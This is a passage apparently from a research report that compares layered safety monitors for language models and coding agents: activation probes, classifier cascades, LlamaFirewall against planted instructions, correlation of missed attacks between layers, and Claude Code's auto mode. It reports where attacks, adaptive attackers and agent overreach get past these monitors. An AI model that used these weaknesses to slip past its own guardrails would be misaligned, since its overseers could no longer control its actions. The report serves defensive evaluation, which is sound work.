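Training the probe is harder than running it, because each training label covers a whole conversation but the probe must give a score at every token. If two conversations open with the same harmless sentences and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this problem and with stray high scores.

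They first smoothed the scores by averaging the logits over the latest 16 tokens. Suppose one token has a logit of 8 and the other fifteen have −2. Alone, a logit of 8 would mean near certainty of harm. The average is (8 − 30)/16, or about −1.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 20%. Averaging therefore prevents a single odd token from triggering a flag but still flags a run of suspicious ones.

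They also changed how much each position counts in training. A position's weight grows exponentially with its smoothed logit, so at the setting they used, a position with a logit of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with −3. Once the probe gives the shared opening a low score, that opening has almost no effect on training. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation has a large effect, which is appropriate because one flag is enough to stop an answer. In live use, a running average that favours recent tokens replaces the 16-token window so that the system has to store only one number.

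Each of the two changes improved the probe, and combining them worked best. The researchers tested it on about 7,000 red-team exchanges, each cut to at most 20,000 tokens. About 1.4% of attacks got past a probe on all layers, slightly more than got past the classifier tuned from Haiku 4.5. Probes on fewer layers did worse. However, the all-layer probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

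### Why a probe and a classifier beat two classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues then averaged the logits of different pairs. Together, the probe and the Haiku-based classifier let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. Pairing the Haiku-based classifier with the smaller text classifier gave only a modest gain, although that pair takes more compute to run.

The difference fits the theory that a second check helps most when it misses different attacks from the first. Both text classifiers read the same words, while the probe reads the guarded model's internal activations. If the model has to decode a disguised request to answer it, those activations may reflect the decoded meaning even when the text looks harmless. This explanation is plausible but unproven. The direct evidence is a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two classifiers order the same attacks from least to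 most suspicious. It was lower between the probe and the Haiku-based classifier than between the two text classifiers, even though all three had learned from broadly the same data.

A lower correlation between scores doesn't guarantee that both classifiers will miss fewer of the same attacks, but here the attack success rates fell as well. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the same data they used to report results, which inflates the results for every pair. The effect is probably small for the probe paired with the Haiku-based classifier, because equal weights did nearly as well as the best ones.

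The final system uses these results twice. The probe watches every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier tuned from Haiku 4.5. The system then decides on a weighted average of the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above 0, and the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2. If the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−1) = 0.65, so the system blocks the exchange even though the classifier's score indicates that it is probably harmless. If the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25, and the exchange passes. In Claude Code's two-stage guardrail, by contrast, the judge's answer alone decides whether a flagged case is blocked. With averaging, an attacker who fools the second stage only slightly may still fail, but the classifier must also be quite confident that an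 exchange is harmless to clear a false alarm.

When the first stage uses almost no compute, the compute formula gives 0.055 units, about one-eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43 units. Cunningham and colleagues report the same reduction.

When a supplier hosts the model, a linear probe runs on the supplier's servers, where an agent on a user's laptop can't tamper with it. But only someone who runs the model can install a probe, so a company that rents a model over the internet can't add its own.

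### How much the comparison can show

Cunningham and colleagues report these results for the four designs. Computing cost is relative to the separate classifiers.

| Design | Computing cost | High-risk finds | Red-team queries | Finds per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
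| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then weighted average | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and convincing. If the separate classifiers increased the model's compute by about the same percentage as the 2025 version did, the final system would increase it by less than 1%.

The improvement in refusal rates is less clear-cut. The final system had a refusal rate of 0.05% in a month-long trial in December 2025, when it ran alongside the live product. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% rate from 2025, which suggests a more than sevenfold drop. But their own rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so the drop from that is about a third. The final system also refused more ordinary traffic than either of the two designs before it.

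The security ranking is based on very few finds. If the first and last designs were equally easy to break, and their 14 finds were spread at random in proportion to the number of queries, the last design would have one find or none about 15% of the time. Its apparent lead over the first could therefore easily be luck. The three newer designs together had 8 finds in 993,000 queries. Chance would produce so few only about 5% of the time, which is fair evidence that the new approach is better but little evidence of which version is best.

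Even that calculation assumes the attackers tried equally hard each time. For the last two designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave red-teamers sample questions with marking schemes. These changes probably made the later tests tougher, so the newer designs are probably better than the table suggests.

The red-teamers also weren't the strongest attackers. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Only one jailbreak got answers to all eight questions against the exchange classifier, and it reportedly took 100 hours to develop. Both results suggest that these guardrails make attacks difficult but not impossible.

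Results for weapons questions may not carry over to agents. A harmful answer usually needs many sentences of forbidden detail, which gives the classifiers many tokens in which to detect it. A harmful tool call may be one short command, and the harm can depend on what the user asked for or who owns a file. Sharma and colleagues list use outside a chatbot as an open question.

### Google's cascade with two thresholds

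*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a different kind of cascade, built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system passes prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold and flags those it scores above an upper one. Only prompts in between go to a second language model, whose answer is final. Anthropic's final cascade runs its second stage on every high score, whereas this one uses the probe's result at both extremes. That saves money, but the second model can't correct the probe's mistakes at either extreme.

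To set the thresholds, the researchers start with every prompt assigned to the language model. They then reassign prompts to the probe from both ends of its score range, at each step choosing those that add the least error per call saved. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe correctly classifies prompts that the language model gets wrong. The table compares their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge.

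| Test set | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| **Miss rate** | | |
| Short attack requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests inside very long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Requests rewritten as stories by an attacking model | 20.7% | 42.5% |
| **False-positive rate** | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% |
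| Ordinary very long prompts | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Harmless questions about security | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Harmless conversations about security | 19.7% | 11.5% |

The probe is better at known jailbreaks and harmless security questions, while Flash is better at gradual escalation and stories, which explains how a cascade can beat both. Kramár and colleagues found that the best combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. They report that it sends 8% of prompts to Flash in one place and about 3% in another. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

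The overall error is also weighted so that a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. With those weights, Flash has an error of 2.0% and the probe 2.6%, although both miss more than 8% of plain attack requests and far more of the disguised ones. The weights suit a service where nearly all traffic is harmless, but would suit an agent less well if a single missed action could wipe a database.

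Long prompts were the hardest to classify. Some test prompts contained one harmful request in about a million tokens of code. A linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of these, because the harmless code outweighed the request in the average. A version that took the highest point of a running average missed 1.7%, but it wrongly flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. The selected probe passes the activations through a small neural network and then finds the worst-scoring stretch of ten tokens.

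Anthropic's probe reads all of the model's layers and was trained differently, so Google's results for single-layer probes don't show that it would fail in the same way. But those results make the 20,000-token limit of Anthropic's tests more of a concern for agents, which can accumulate very long histories of files and tool results.

In theory, an attacker could learn from being blocked, so Kramár and colleagues also tested this. They gave an attacking model up to ten turns and told it after each one whether it had got past the monitor. It did no better than it would have by repeating its first attempt independently the same number of times. They tested only one attacking model and one procedure, so a better attacker might still learn. Because repetition works best against verdicts that are partly random, they prefer fixed thresholds to choosing between thresholds at random.

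Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini. Like the probes tested, they monitor what users send to the model, so the results don't show how well a probe would detect a harmful tool call in the model's output.

### Specialist detectors for agents

Meta's *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) is closer to this report's subject because its tests involve agents that use tools. It combines the three scanners described earlier: PromptGuard 2 for jailbreak phrasing, AlignmentCheck for shifts away from the user's goal, and CodeShield for insecure code.

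LlamaFirewall's three components mostly handle different risks, with some overlap. In Meta's list of risks, only AlignmentCheck covers planted instructions that redirect an agent without jailbreak phrasing, and only CodeShield covers code that is insecure by accident. All three cover malicious code that an attacker plants through the agent. Some kinds of harm therefore have no second layer of protection if the one component that covers them fails.

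The main test used *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material that the agent reads. MarkTechPost's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025) gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 alone | 7.5% |
| AlignmentCheck alone | 2.9% |
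| Both | 1.75% |

AlignmentCheck accounts for most of the reduction in successful attacks. Adding it to PromptGuard removes about three-quarters of the remaining successful attacks, while adding PromptGuard to AlignmentCheck removes about 40%. If the two missed attacks independently, about 1.2% of attacks would succeed against the combination. The actual figure is higher, which suggests that some attacks are hard for both to detect.

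The combination reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 47.7% to 42.7%, according to *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026), a guide to connecting the framework to OpenAI's coding agent. The agent therefore lost about one in ten of the tasks it would otherwise have finished. The guide attributes the result to all three scanners, but Chennabasappa and colleagues combined only PromptGuard and AlignmentCheck and measured CodeShield separately.

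On a set of labelled code samples, CodeShield found 79% of the insecure ones, and 96% of what it flagged was insecure. The 96% figure would be lower in daily use if insecure code is rarer there than in the samples.

AlignmentCheck's good score partly hides its weaknesses. On a private Meta test set, it caught only 83% of attacks, at a false-positive rate of 2.5%, according to the news summary *Cybersecurity for Agents*. Chennabasappa and colleagues call it "still experimental". Meta's *AlignmentCheck* documentation explains that it is a language model that works from a few example cases in its prompt and reads the agent's full reasoning. It therefore has more evidence of what the agent intends than Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code has, but the agent's excuses could also mislead it.

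The starting figure of 17.6% also depends heavily on which model runs the agent. In the original *AgentDojo* tests, attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 48% of the time and against Command-R+ only 1% of the time. The low rate is weak evidence that Command-R+ is safer, since it completed only 25% of tasks even without an attack, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. LlamaFirewall's tenfold reduction might therefore be larger or smaller with a different model running the agent.

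A more serious limitation is that *AgentDojo*'s standard attacks are fixed in advance, while a real attacker can adapt to the guardrail. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks to test this. In one test, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model, resisted more than 90% of the fixed attacks without any guardrail. Adding PIGuard, a trained detector of planted instructions, reduced the fixed attacks' success rate to zero but also cut the share of tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. With PIGuard in place, the generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attacks had without it.

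PromptGuard 2 also did poorly. *ROPE* (2026) ran *AutoDojo*'s attacks against an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, and the detector by itself lowered their success rate only from 52.5% to 49.7%. It had stopped more than half of the fixed attacks in Meta's test. The agents and tasks weren't identical, but the size of the gap suggests that much of the protection measured in Meta's test came from recognising familiar wording. AlignmentCheck might hold up better because it looks at the agent's behaviour, but its 2.9% also comes from the fixed attacks.

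## Statistical studies of whether layers miss the same attacks

Tests of combined guardrails usually report how many attacks got past the whole combination, but rarely whether the layers missed the same ones. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a research agenda, says a key unanswered question is whether an agent's protective layers fail independently enough for stacking them to give real assurance. Two 2026 studies measured this directly, one on agents' actions and the other on a chatbot under attack. Both used φ, the correlation between two layers' misses.

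### Rules and judges on agent actions

Yang gave 1,119 labelled agent actions to five layers. One was a set of fixed rules that match text patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges: Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and one OpenAI model. Misses are counted on the 560 actions that should have been blocked. No layer altered an action before another layer checked it, so Yang could collect each layer's verdicts separately and then count how often any combination of layers missed the same action.

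A layer could also return "review", which sends the action to a person. Yang scored everything twice, counting a review first as a catch and then as a miss. The OpenAI judge returned "review" on 47 of the 560 actions, so its miss rate is 1.4% if reviews count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. The figures below count a review as a miss, which is appropriate for an agent that runs with nobody available to review its actions.

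| Combination | Harmful actions that every layer missed | Equivalent number of independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet judges | 53 of 560 (9.5%) | 1.22 |
| Haiku and Opus judges | 35 of 560 (6.3%) | 1.32 |
| All four judges | 19 of 560 (3.4%) | 1.65 |
| Rules and Haiku judge | 14 of 560 (2.5%) | 1.86 |
| Rules and Opus judge | 7 of 560 (1.3%) | 2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 of 560 (0.4%) | 2.77 |

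The correlation φ between pairs of judges ranged from 0.33 to 0.60, with a median of 0.43, and all six correlations were statistically significant. Between the rules and each judge, φ ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, with a median of 0.014, and none of the four correlations was significant. The rules combined with any single judge missed fewer actions than all four judges combined. But if a review counts as a catch, the four judges combined missed only 5 actions, and three of the four rule-and-judge pairs missed more.

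Under both scorings, adding the rules to a panel of three judges caught more of the actions the panel had missed than adding the fourth judge did. The totals over the four possible panels were 86 for the rules and 22 for the fourth judge, or 31 and 21 when reviews count as catches.

Yang's study detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but Yang does not call them independent, which would be a stronger claim. Before collecting the new judge verdicts, Yang set a limit on how much association would still count as independence, and the data were too imprecise to show that any of the rule pairs met it.

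A layer can also add little protection despite low correlation if it misses many attacks itself. On one set of 87 harmful actions, mostly involving cloud services, identity systems and automated software builds, the rules missed 53%, compared with about 6% on the other two sets. Even if its misses are independent of its partner's, a layer that misses half of the harmful actions only halves the number its partner misses. Yang then added rules written for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth. The judges had already caught all of those actions, so the combined guardrail caught no more than before.

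The rules and all three sets of actions came from Yang's own project, which is a further reason for caution. Yang therefore also ran the rules and the three Claude judges on 558 risky shell scripts from another team. Every layer missed most of them. The rules missed 431, and the judges missed between 336 and 407. On these scripts, the misses of the rule-and-judge pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. They still overlapped less than the judges' misses did with each other, but the near-zero correlation in the main result may partly reflect cases that suited the rules.

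A guardrail that blocks an action when any layer flags it will block fewer harmless actions if its layers' false alarms overlap than if they are independent. In two of the sets, the rules wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions, and each of the four judges wrongly flagged at most one of those 17. Combining the rules with one of these judges would therefore produce almost as many false alarms as the two produce separately. A fifth judge, from DeepSeek, also raised 17 false alarms, 6 of them on actions that the rules had wrongly flagged, so that pair would block 28 harmless actions, or about 11%.

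### How much overlap the attack itself produces

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot with weak safety training. Two were filters for statistically odd text, two were probes on the model's activations, and one was a guard model that classifies prompts and answers. The sixth added an instruction that encourages refusal. The seventh, the perturbation aggregator, ran the model on several slightly altered copies of the prompt and followed the majority response.

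An automated search tested each safeguard with the same 100 harmful requests. For each request, it tried to find a wording that would get past the safeguard and draw out a harmful answer. This produced a list of 100 successes and failures per safeguard, and φ between two lists measures whether the same requests broke both safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the procedure three times.

Of the 21 possible pairs among the seven safeguards, the 15 without the guard model had φ values from 0.49 to 0.65. Some overlap would arise even between unrelated safeguards, because some requests are easier to get answered than others, so these values can make a shared weakness look more serious than it is.

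To measure how much overlap this produces, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack on the model without a safeguard, again three times from different random starting points. Pairwise agreement between the three lists of successes was φ = 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. Because there was no safeguard, that agreement can come only from the requests, the attack and the automated grading of the answers. The φ for a pair of safeguards has to exceed this average to be evidence about the safeguards themselves.

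No pair exceeded the control by enough to distinguish the difference from noise. Five of the 15 pairs were above 0.620, the highest by 0.026, but the three control values themselves span 0.094. When the comparison was repeated with a human annotator's labels for the responses that a person had checked, no pair was above the control. The results therefore don't show that the overlap comes from the particular safeguards in a pair. They aren't evidence of independence either, since 0.6 is far from zero.

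The six pairs that include the guard model had a φ between 0.01 and 0.11. The guard model let only 3% of the attacks succeed, and a list with so few successes can't correlate strongly with the others, so the low φ is not evidence of valuable diversity.

The first version of this study, released in August 2026, had no such control because it ran each search only once. Yang treats this seven-layer study as the closest earlier measurement. It found a positive φ, from 0.30 to 0.75, in all 15 pairs it could measure. It left out the guard model's pairs because attacks almost never got past that layer. The φ values for Yang's judges fall in the same range. However, the revised paper of November 2026 reports that an earlier version had let searches against different safeguards share random numbers. If neither safeguard interferes, such searches are identical, which raises φ for reasons unrelated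 to the safeguards. The positive correlations in the August version are therefore weaker evidence than they seemed in October, before the revision.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured how much of the overlap remains among equally difficult requests. They defined a request's difficulty as the share of runs in which the unguarded model answered it. With difficulty held constant, the average φ across the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounts for 71% of the association. They also estimated this share with a statistical model in which the safeguards have only the difficulty of the requests in common. The model predicted a φ of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value.

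These shares vary with the model, the attack and how they are estimated. The first method gave 34% on Llama-2-7B, a chatbot that refuses much more readily, and 48% with a different kind of attack on Vicuna. For pairs of judges, Yang's estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other layers were used to measure difficulty and how reviews were scored. Yang concluded that the data don't determine the share.

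Difficulty explained the least in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine language models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another. The majority vote was 22 percentage points less accurate than independent voters would have been, and difficulty explained only 6.8% of that shortfall. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed, and the questions that divide people may not be the ones models get wrong. I expect a measure based on models' own failures would explain more, as it did in the other two studies.

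If layers miss the same attacks because those attacks are hard to detect, a defender has a reason to add a different kind of layer instead of another of the same kind. The cause of the overlap doesn't change how many attacks get through today.

### Running the layers together

Both versions of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study compared the full stack with an estimate based on testing each safeguard separately. They began with 100 harmless prompts. The model refused 8 of them with no safeguards, and between 8 and 39 with a single safeguard. In the revised version, 60 prompts were refused by at least one safeguard when each ran alone. If the refusals had been independent, the total would have been about 81, so the safeguards seemed to be refusing many of the same prompts. Stacking them would therefore block fewer harmless prompts than independence would predict.

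The assembled stack refused all 60 of those prompts and another 23 that no safeguard had refused alone, for a total of 83. This is probably because two of the safeguards change what the model receives, one by adding an instruction and the other by altering the prompt. The model then refuses more often, and the probes read activations that did not occur in the separate tests. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the estimated refusal rate was 90%, and the assembled stack refused 99.5%.

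The estimate was also too optimistic about attacks. When the six safeguards other than the guard model were each attacked separately, 47.3% of attempts succeeded against all six. A direct attack on the six together succeeded 57.3% of the time, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0018). The strongest of the six alone let through 64.7%, so stacking them lowered the success rate by about 7 percentage points, rather than the 17 implied by the separate tests. The researchers also built and attacked four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member.

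Attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against the full stack, including the guard model, and 3.0% of the time against the guard model alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Adding the other six layers to the guard model raised refusals of harmless prompts from 26% to 83% with no measurable gain in security.

The August version found the opposite error on attacks. Its separate tests predicted that 19% of attacks would get past six layers, but the direct attack succeeded on none of the 100 requests. The revised search starts from prompts that already work on the unguarded model, which probably makes it stronger, although other settings changed too. A low success rate against an assembled stack can therefore simply reflect a weak search.

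Yang's count of joint misses avoids interactions between layers, because none of those layers rewrites an action. Many real agent guardrails, however, have parts that affect one another. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a coding agent that sometimes had to upload a report to an approved service, while planted instructions told it to send a secret as well. A sandbox with no network access prevented all the observed harm, but with it the agent completed only 12 of 24 harmless runs in the larger of two test sets.

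To restore the uploads, they added a mediator, a program outside the sandbox that sends any request the guardrail has approved. The uploads worked again, but secrets now reached the approved service too, because the guardrail checked each request's destination but not its contents. The experiments were small and used a single model, but they show a failure that measuring each layer's miss rate separately would not reveal, because the mediator reopened a route that the sandbox had closed.

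### Choosing layers

The evidence best supports combining different methods, such as rules and a judge. Alotaibi and Ahmed also mixed methods and found no pair that stood out, but this conflicts with Yang's result less than it appears to, because two of their seven safeguards, a text filter and a probe, blocked none of the 800 attack prompts given to all seven. Those two had a φ of 1.000 because neither blocked anything. Yang's rules caught most harmful actions in two of the three sets, so they could contribute to a combined system.

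Combining layers that read different inputs is also promising, as the pairing of Anthropic's activation probe with a text classifier suggested. In an agent, a layer's input can determine what it is able to check at all. Singh and Srinivasa point out that a guardrail at the tool call can read the contents of an upload, while the sandbox can check only its destination. But the sandbox can detect which file a command finally reaches, which a guardrail may not be able to determine from reading the command.

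Choosing judges from different developers has helped much less, despite the hope that different training data would lead to different mistakes. Yang's OpenAI and DeepSeek judges together were equivalent to 1.26 independent layers, about the same as two Claude judges. Kohli's nine models had an average φ of 0.39, which makes their majority vote equivalent to about two independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated product labelling, found that judges' errors were less correlated across model families (0.34) than within them (0.53), but its 21 judges still amounted to roughly 2.6 independent votes.

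Picking the least correlated candidates isn't a reliable way to choose layers either. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, compared how well 24 models spotted sabotaged code and found that low correlation barely predicted which pairs would work well together, and that different pretraining gave no measurable gain. A weak classifier can look diverse because it makes different errors from the others.

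It is more useful to count the harmful actions that a candidate catches and the existing guardrail misses, using cases like those the agent will meet. That count can differ a lot by type of input. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) found that the errors of detectors of planted instructions were concentrated on certain kinds of text but not identical, and that no detector was best everywhere. Yang recommends then measuring the assembled stack, as do Alotaibi and Ahmed. The measurement should include harmless tasks as well as attacks.

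### New and adaptive attacks

Yang's actions were fixed in advance, and no attacker adapted them to the layers, so the 2 joint misses in 560 describe only that collection. The collection isn't a random sample of future attacks, but even if it were, the true rate of joint misses could plausibly be as high as 1.3%. An attacker who finds one action that every layer misses can also use it again.

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their experiment with an adaptive attacker, a language model that reads the chatbot's replies and rewrites its requests. Their results show how much a study's findings depend on the attacker it uses. The adaptive attacker made about a thirtieth as many attempts as the first one and did worse against six of the safeguards, but it succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first attacker. That is almost as often as it succeeded against the chatbot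 with no safeguard (22%), yet a designer who had seen only the first attack would have relied on the guard model.

The method also works worst on strong guardrails, because estimating φ requires failures. On Llama-2, the first attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests even without a safeguard, and the three control values ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too wide a range to serve as a baseline for any pair. For a guardrail that fails once in several thousand actions, researchers would need a very large number of attacks to learn whether its layers fail together. Neither study measured the correlation between layers that guard an agent's actions while an attacker adapts to them, and Yang lists this as an open question.

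## Trials and usage records of one widely used guardrail

Auto mode, the guardrail in Anthropic's Claude Code, checks agents that programmers use in their daily work. The evidence on it therefore includes a trial with human reviewers, records of real sessions and results on test sets. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default on most of its paid plans in August. By late November, new interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor started in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation, *Permission modes*. Anthropic produced or commissioned most of the favourable figures, while three university teams have published much less favourable ones.

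### The repository task under auto mode

In the repository example, Claude Code first compares each tool call with rules written by the user or an administrator. A narrow rule might allow the command that runs the project's tests, and that command then skips the classifier. Auto mode suspends rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would exempt the most dangerous commands from review.

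The classifier reviews every action except file reads and edits inside the project folder. That includes the request to fetch the style guide and any shell command that deletes files or branches. The scanner for planted instructions checks the fetched style guide before the agent reads it.

The classifier is a general-purpose language model with a long prompt. In March it was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by November the default was Sonnet 5. Most of the prompt is fixed, but customers can edit its lists of infrastructure to trust, actions to block and exceptions to allow. The prompt tells the model to compare each action with the block rules, then with the exceptions, and then with what the user asked for.

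Both stages of the cascade use this prompt, with different final instructions. In the first stage, the model must answer yes or no immediately and block if in doubt. In the second, it must reason carefully about a flagged action. Because the rest of the prompt is identical, the second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first.

If the agent tries to delete old branches on the shared server, the first stage should flag the deletion and the second should confirm the block. Pushing the tidied files to the agent's working branch falls under a standard exception. The classifier is supposed to block a few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even if the user asks for them. The user then has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

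If the agent hands the branch clean-up to a second agent, or sub-agent, the classifier makes three checks. It reviews the assignment before the sub-agent starts, because the assignment replaces the user's message inside the sub-agent, and anything the main agent wrote there would look like the user's own request. While the sub-agent works, the classifier puts each of its actions through the same rules and stages as the main agent's. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its work as described earlier, in case planted instructions took over the sub-agent partway through.

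When auto mode blocks an action, the agent learns the reason, or at least which rule applied, and looks for a safer way to continue. After 3 denials in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, Anthropic wrote that an unattended run, with nobody to ask, would end at this point. According to the November documentation, the blocked action still doesn't happen in such a run, but the agent keeps working, so the thresholds no longer limit how often an unattended agent can try.

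### What the classifier does not read

Anthropic withholds tool results from the classifier, along with the agent's prose, mainly to defend against planted instructions. A web page that takes over the agent can't directly influence the classifier, which never receives the page. If the style guide contains an instruction to post the project's passwords somewhere, the classifier receives only the agent's upload command, and it should block that command because the user never asked for the upload.

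The drawback is that the classifier lacks the information the agent got from its tools. For example, the agent might list the branches and then propose deleting one called "login-fix". The command contains only the branch's name, so without the list the classifier can't determine whether the branch belongs to a colleague, or even whether the agent made up the name.

Anthropic accepted this drawback in March, but has since made Claude Code look up some of the missing facts itself, which is a safer way to supply them. For example, before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also receives the project's file of standing instructions for the agent.

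### Gains and losses from the second stage

Anthropic's March results show the performance of the first stage alone and of both stages together:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Real overreaching actions missed (52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

For every 10,000 harmless actions, the second stage reduces the number of wrong blocks from 850 to 40, but it also clears some actions that the first stage rightly flagged. The guardrail missed 17% of overreaching actions. The first stage missed 6.6%, and the second wrongly cleared another 10.4%, which was about 61% of the misses and about one in nine of the overreaching actions it received. The second stage did better on the synthetic leaks, wrongly clearing about one in 25, but still caused 68% of the misses.

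The figures for real overreach come from only 52 actions, so a miss rate of 17% means about nine misses. The 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples, runs from about 9% to 30%, so the true rate for such actions could be little more than half the reported one or nearly double it. The 6.6% figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, which suggests that it averages several runs.

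The interval accounts only for chance, and the choice of cases adds uncertainty. The 52 actions come from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or a later review flagged it, so overreach that nobody noticed is missing. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on this set, which probably makes the 6.6% lower than it would be on new cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the dangerous action but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes) doesn't authorise overwriting the branch's history on the server. Anthropic found no change to the prompt that fixed this without making the classifier worse overall. The November documentation sets a strict standard for consent, under which the user must name both the action and the detail that makes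 it dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite, to clear a block. The approval normally covers one action. Anthropic's August results don't include a new miss rate for real overreach, so they don't show how well the classifier now applies such a standard.

At a miss rate of 17%, the earlier formula for repeated tries gives a 43% chance that at least one of three independent tries gets through.

### OpenAI's reviewer for Codex

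Auto-review, the equivalent in OpenAI's Codex, reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox, but it receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning, and can make read-only checks. It could therefore find out who owns a branch, but it can also be exposed to planted instructions and the agent's excuses. Codex interrupts the agent after 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

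In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI reported tests of a reviewer that used GPT-5.4 with low reasoning effort. It missed 9.7% of synthetic overreaching actions and 0.7% of harmful actions prompted by planted instructions. The 0.7% figure covers only remote code execution, theft of secrets and uploads to outside addresses. When the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose to 9.8%, although they thought most of these misses weren't serious enough to block. On a third test, MonitoringBench, the miss rate was 3.9%, but a run counted as caught if the reviewer would have denied any action in it.

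The reviewer approved 99.1% of real internal requests that users had approved, so the other 0.9% would be false positives if the users were always right. We can't use these figures to rank Auto-review against auto mode, because OpenAI's overreaching actions were synthetic while Anthropic's were real, and the two guardrails review different shares of an agent's work. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they warn against relying on it to stop a model that strategically hides its intentions.

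### Vague requests

Outside tests give much higher miss rates, largely because they focus on requests that don't say exactly what the agent may touch. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests for routine jobs such as deleting stale branches and restarting services. Some named an exact target, and others gave only a range of ticket numbers. A fixed policy determined which targets were permitted. Auto mode's classifier allowed 70.3% of the overreaching actions that reached it and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Including overreaching actions that never reached the classifier, the miss rate was 81%.

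Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with Anthropic's 17%, which measures accidental overreach in ordinary work. Their test places forbidden targets beside very similar permitted ones. Also, a language model labelled the actions in their test, although a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

One result suggests that the classifier responds more to how risky the setting looks than to what the user has authorised. The false-positive rate was 34.8% for targets in production or other shared environments, compared with 9.2% for lower-risk targets. The miss rate was only modestly lower for the riskier targets, at 74.7% compared with 88.1%.

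A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found that the requests cause much of the problem. Shimeng Yang (not the Yang who measured joint misses), Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 requests in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese Qwen team. They recorded the agents' actions, then had each guardrail judge them again with and without a sentence stating the permitted scope. One sentence allowed the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a certain user and component.

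| Guardrail | Out-of-scope actions | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

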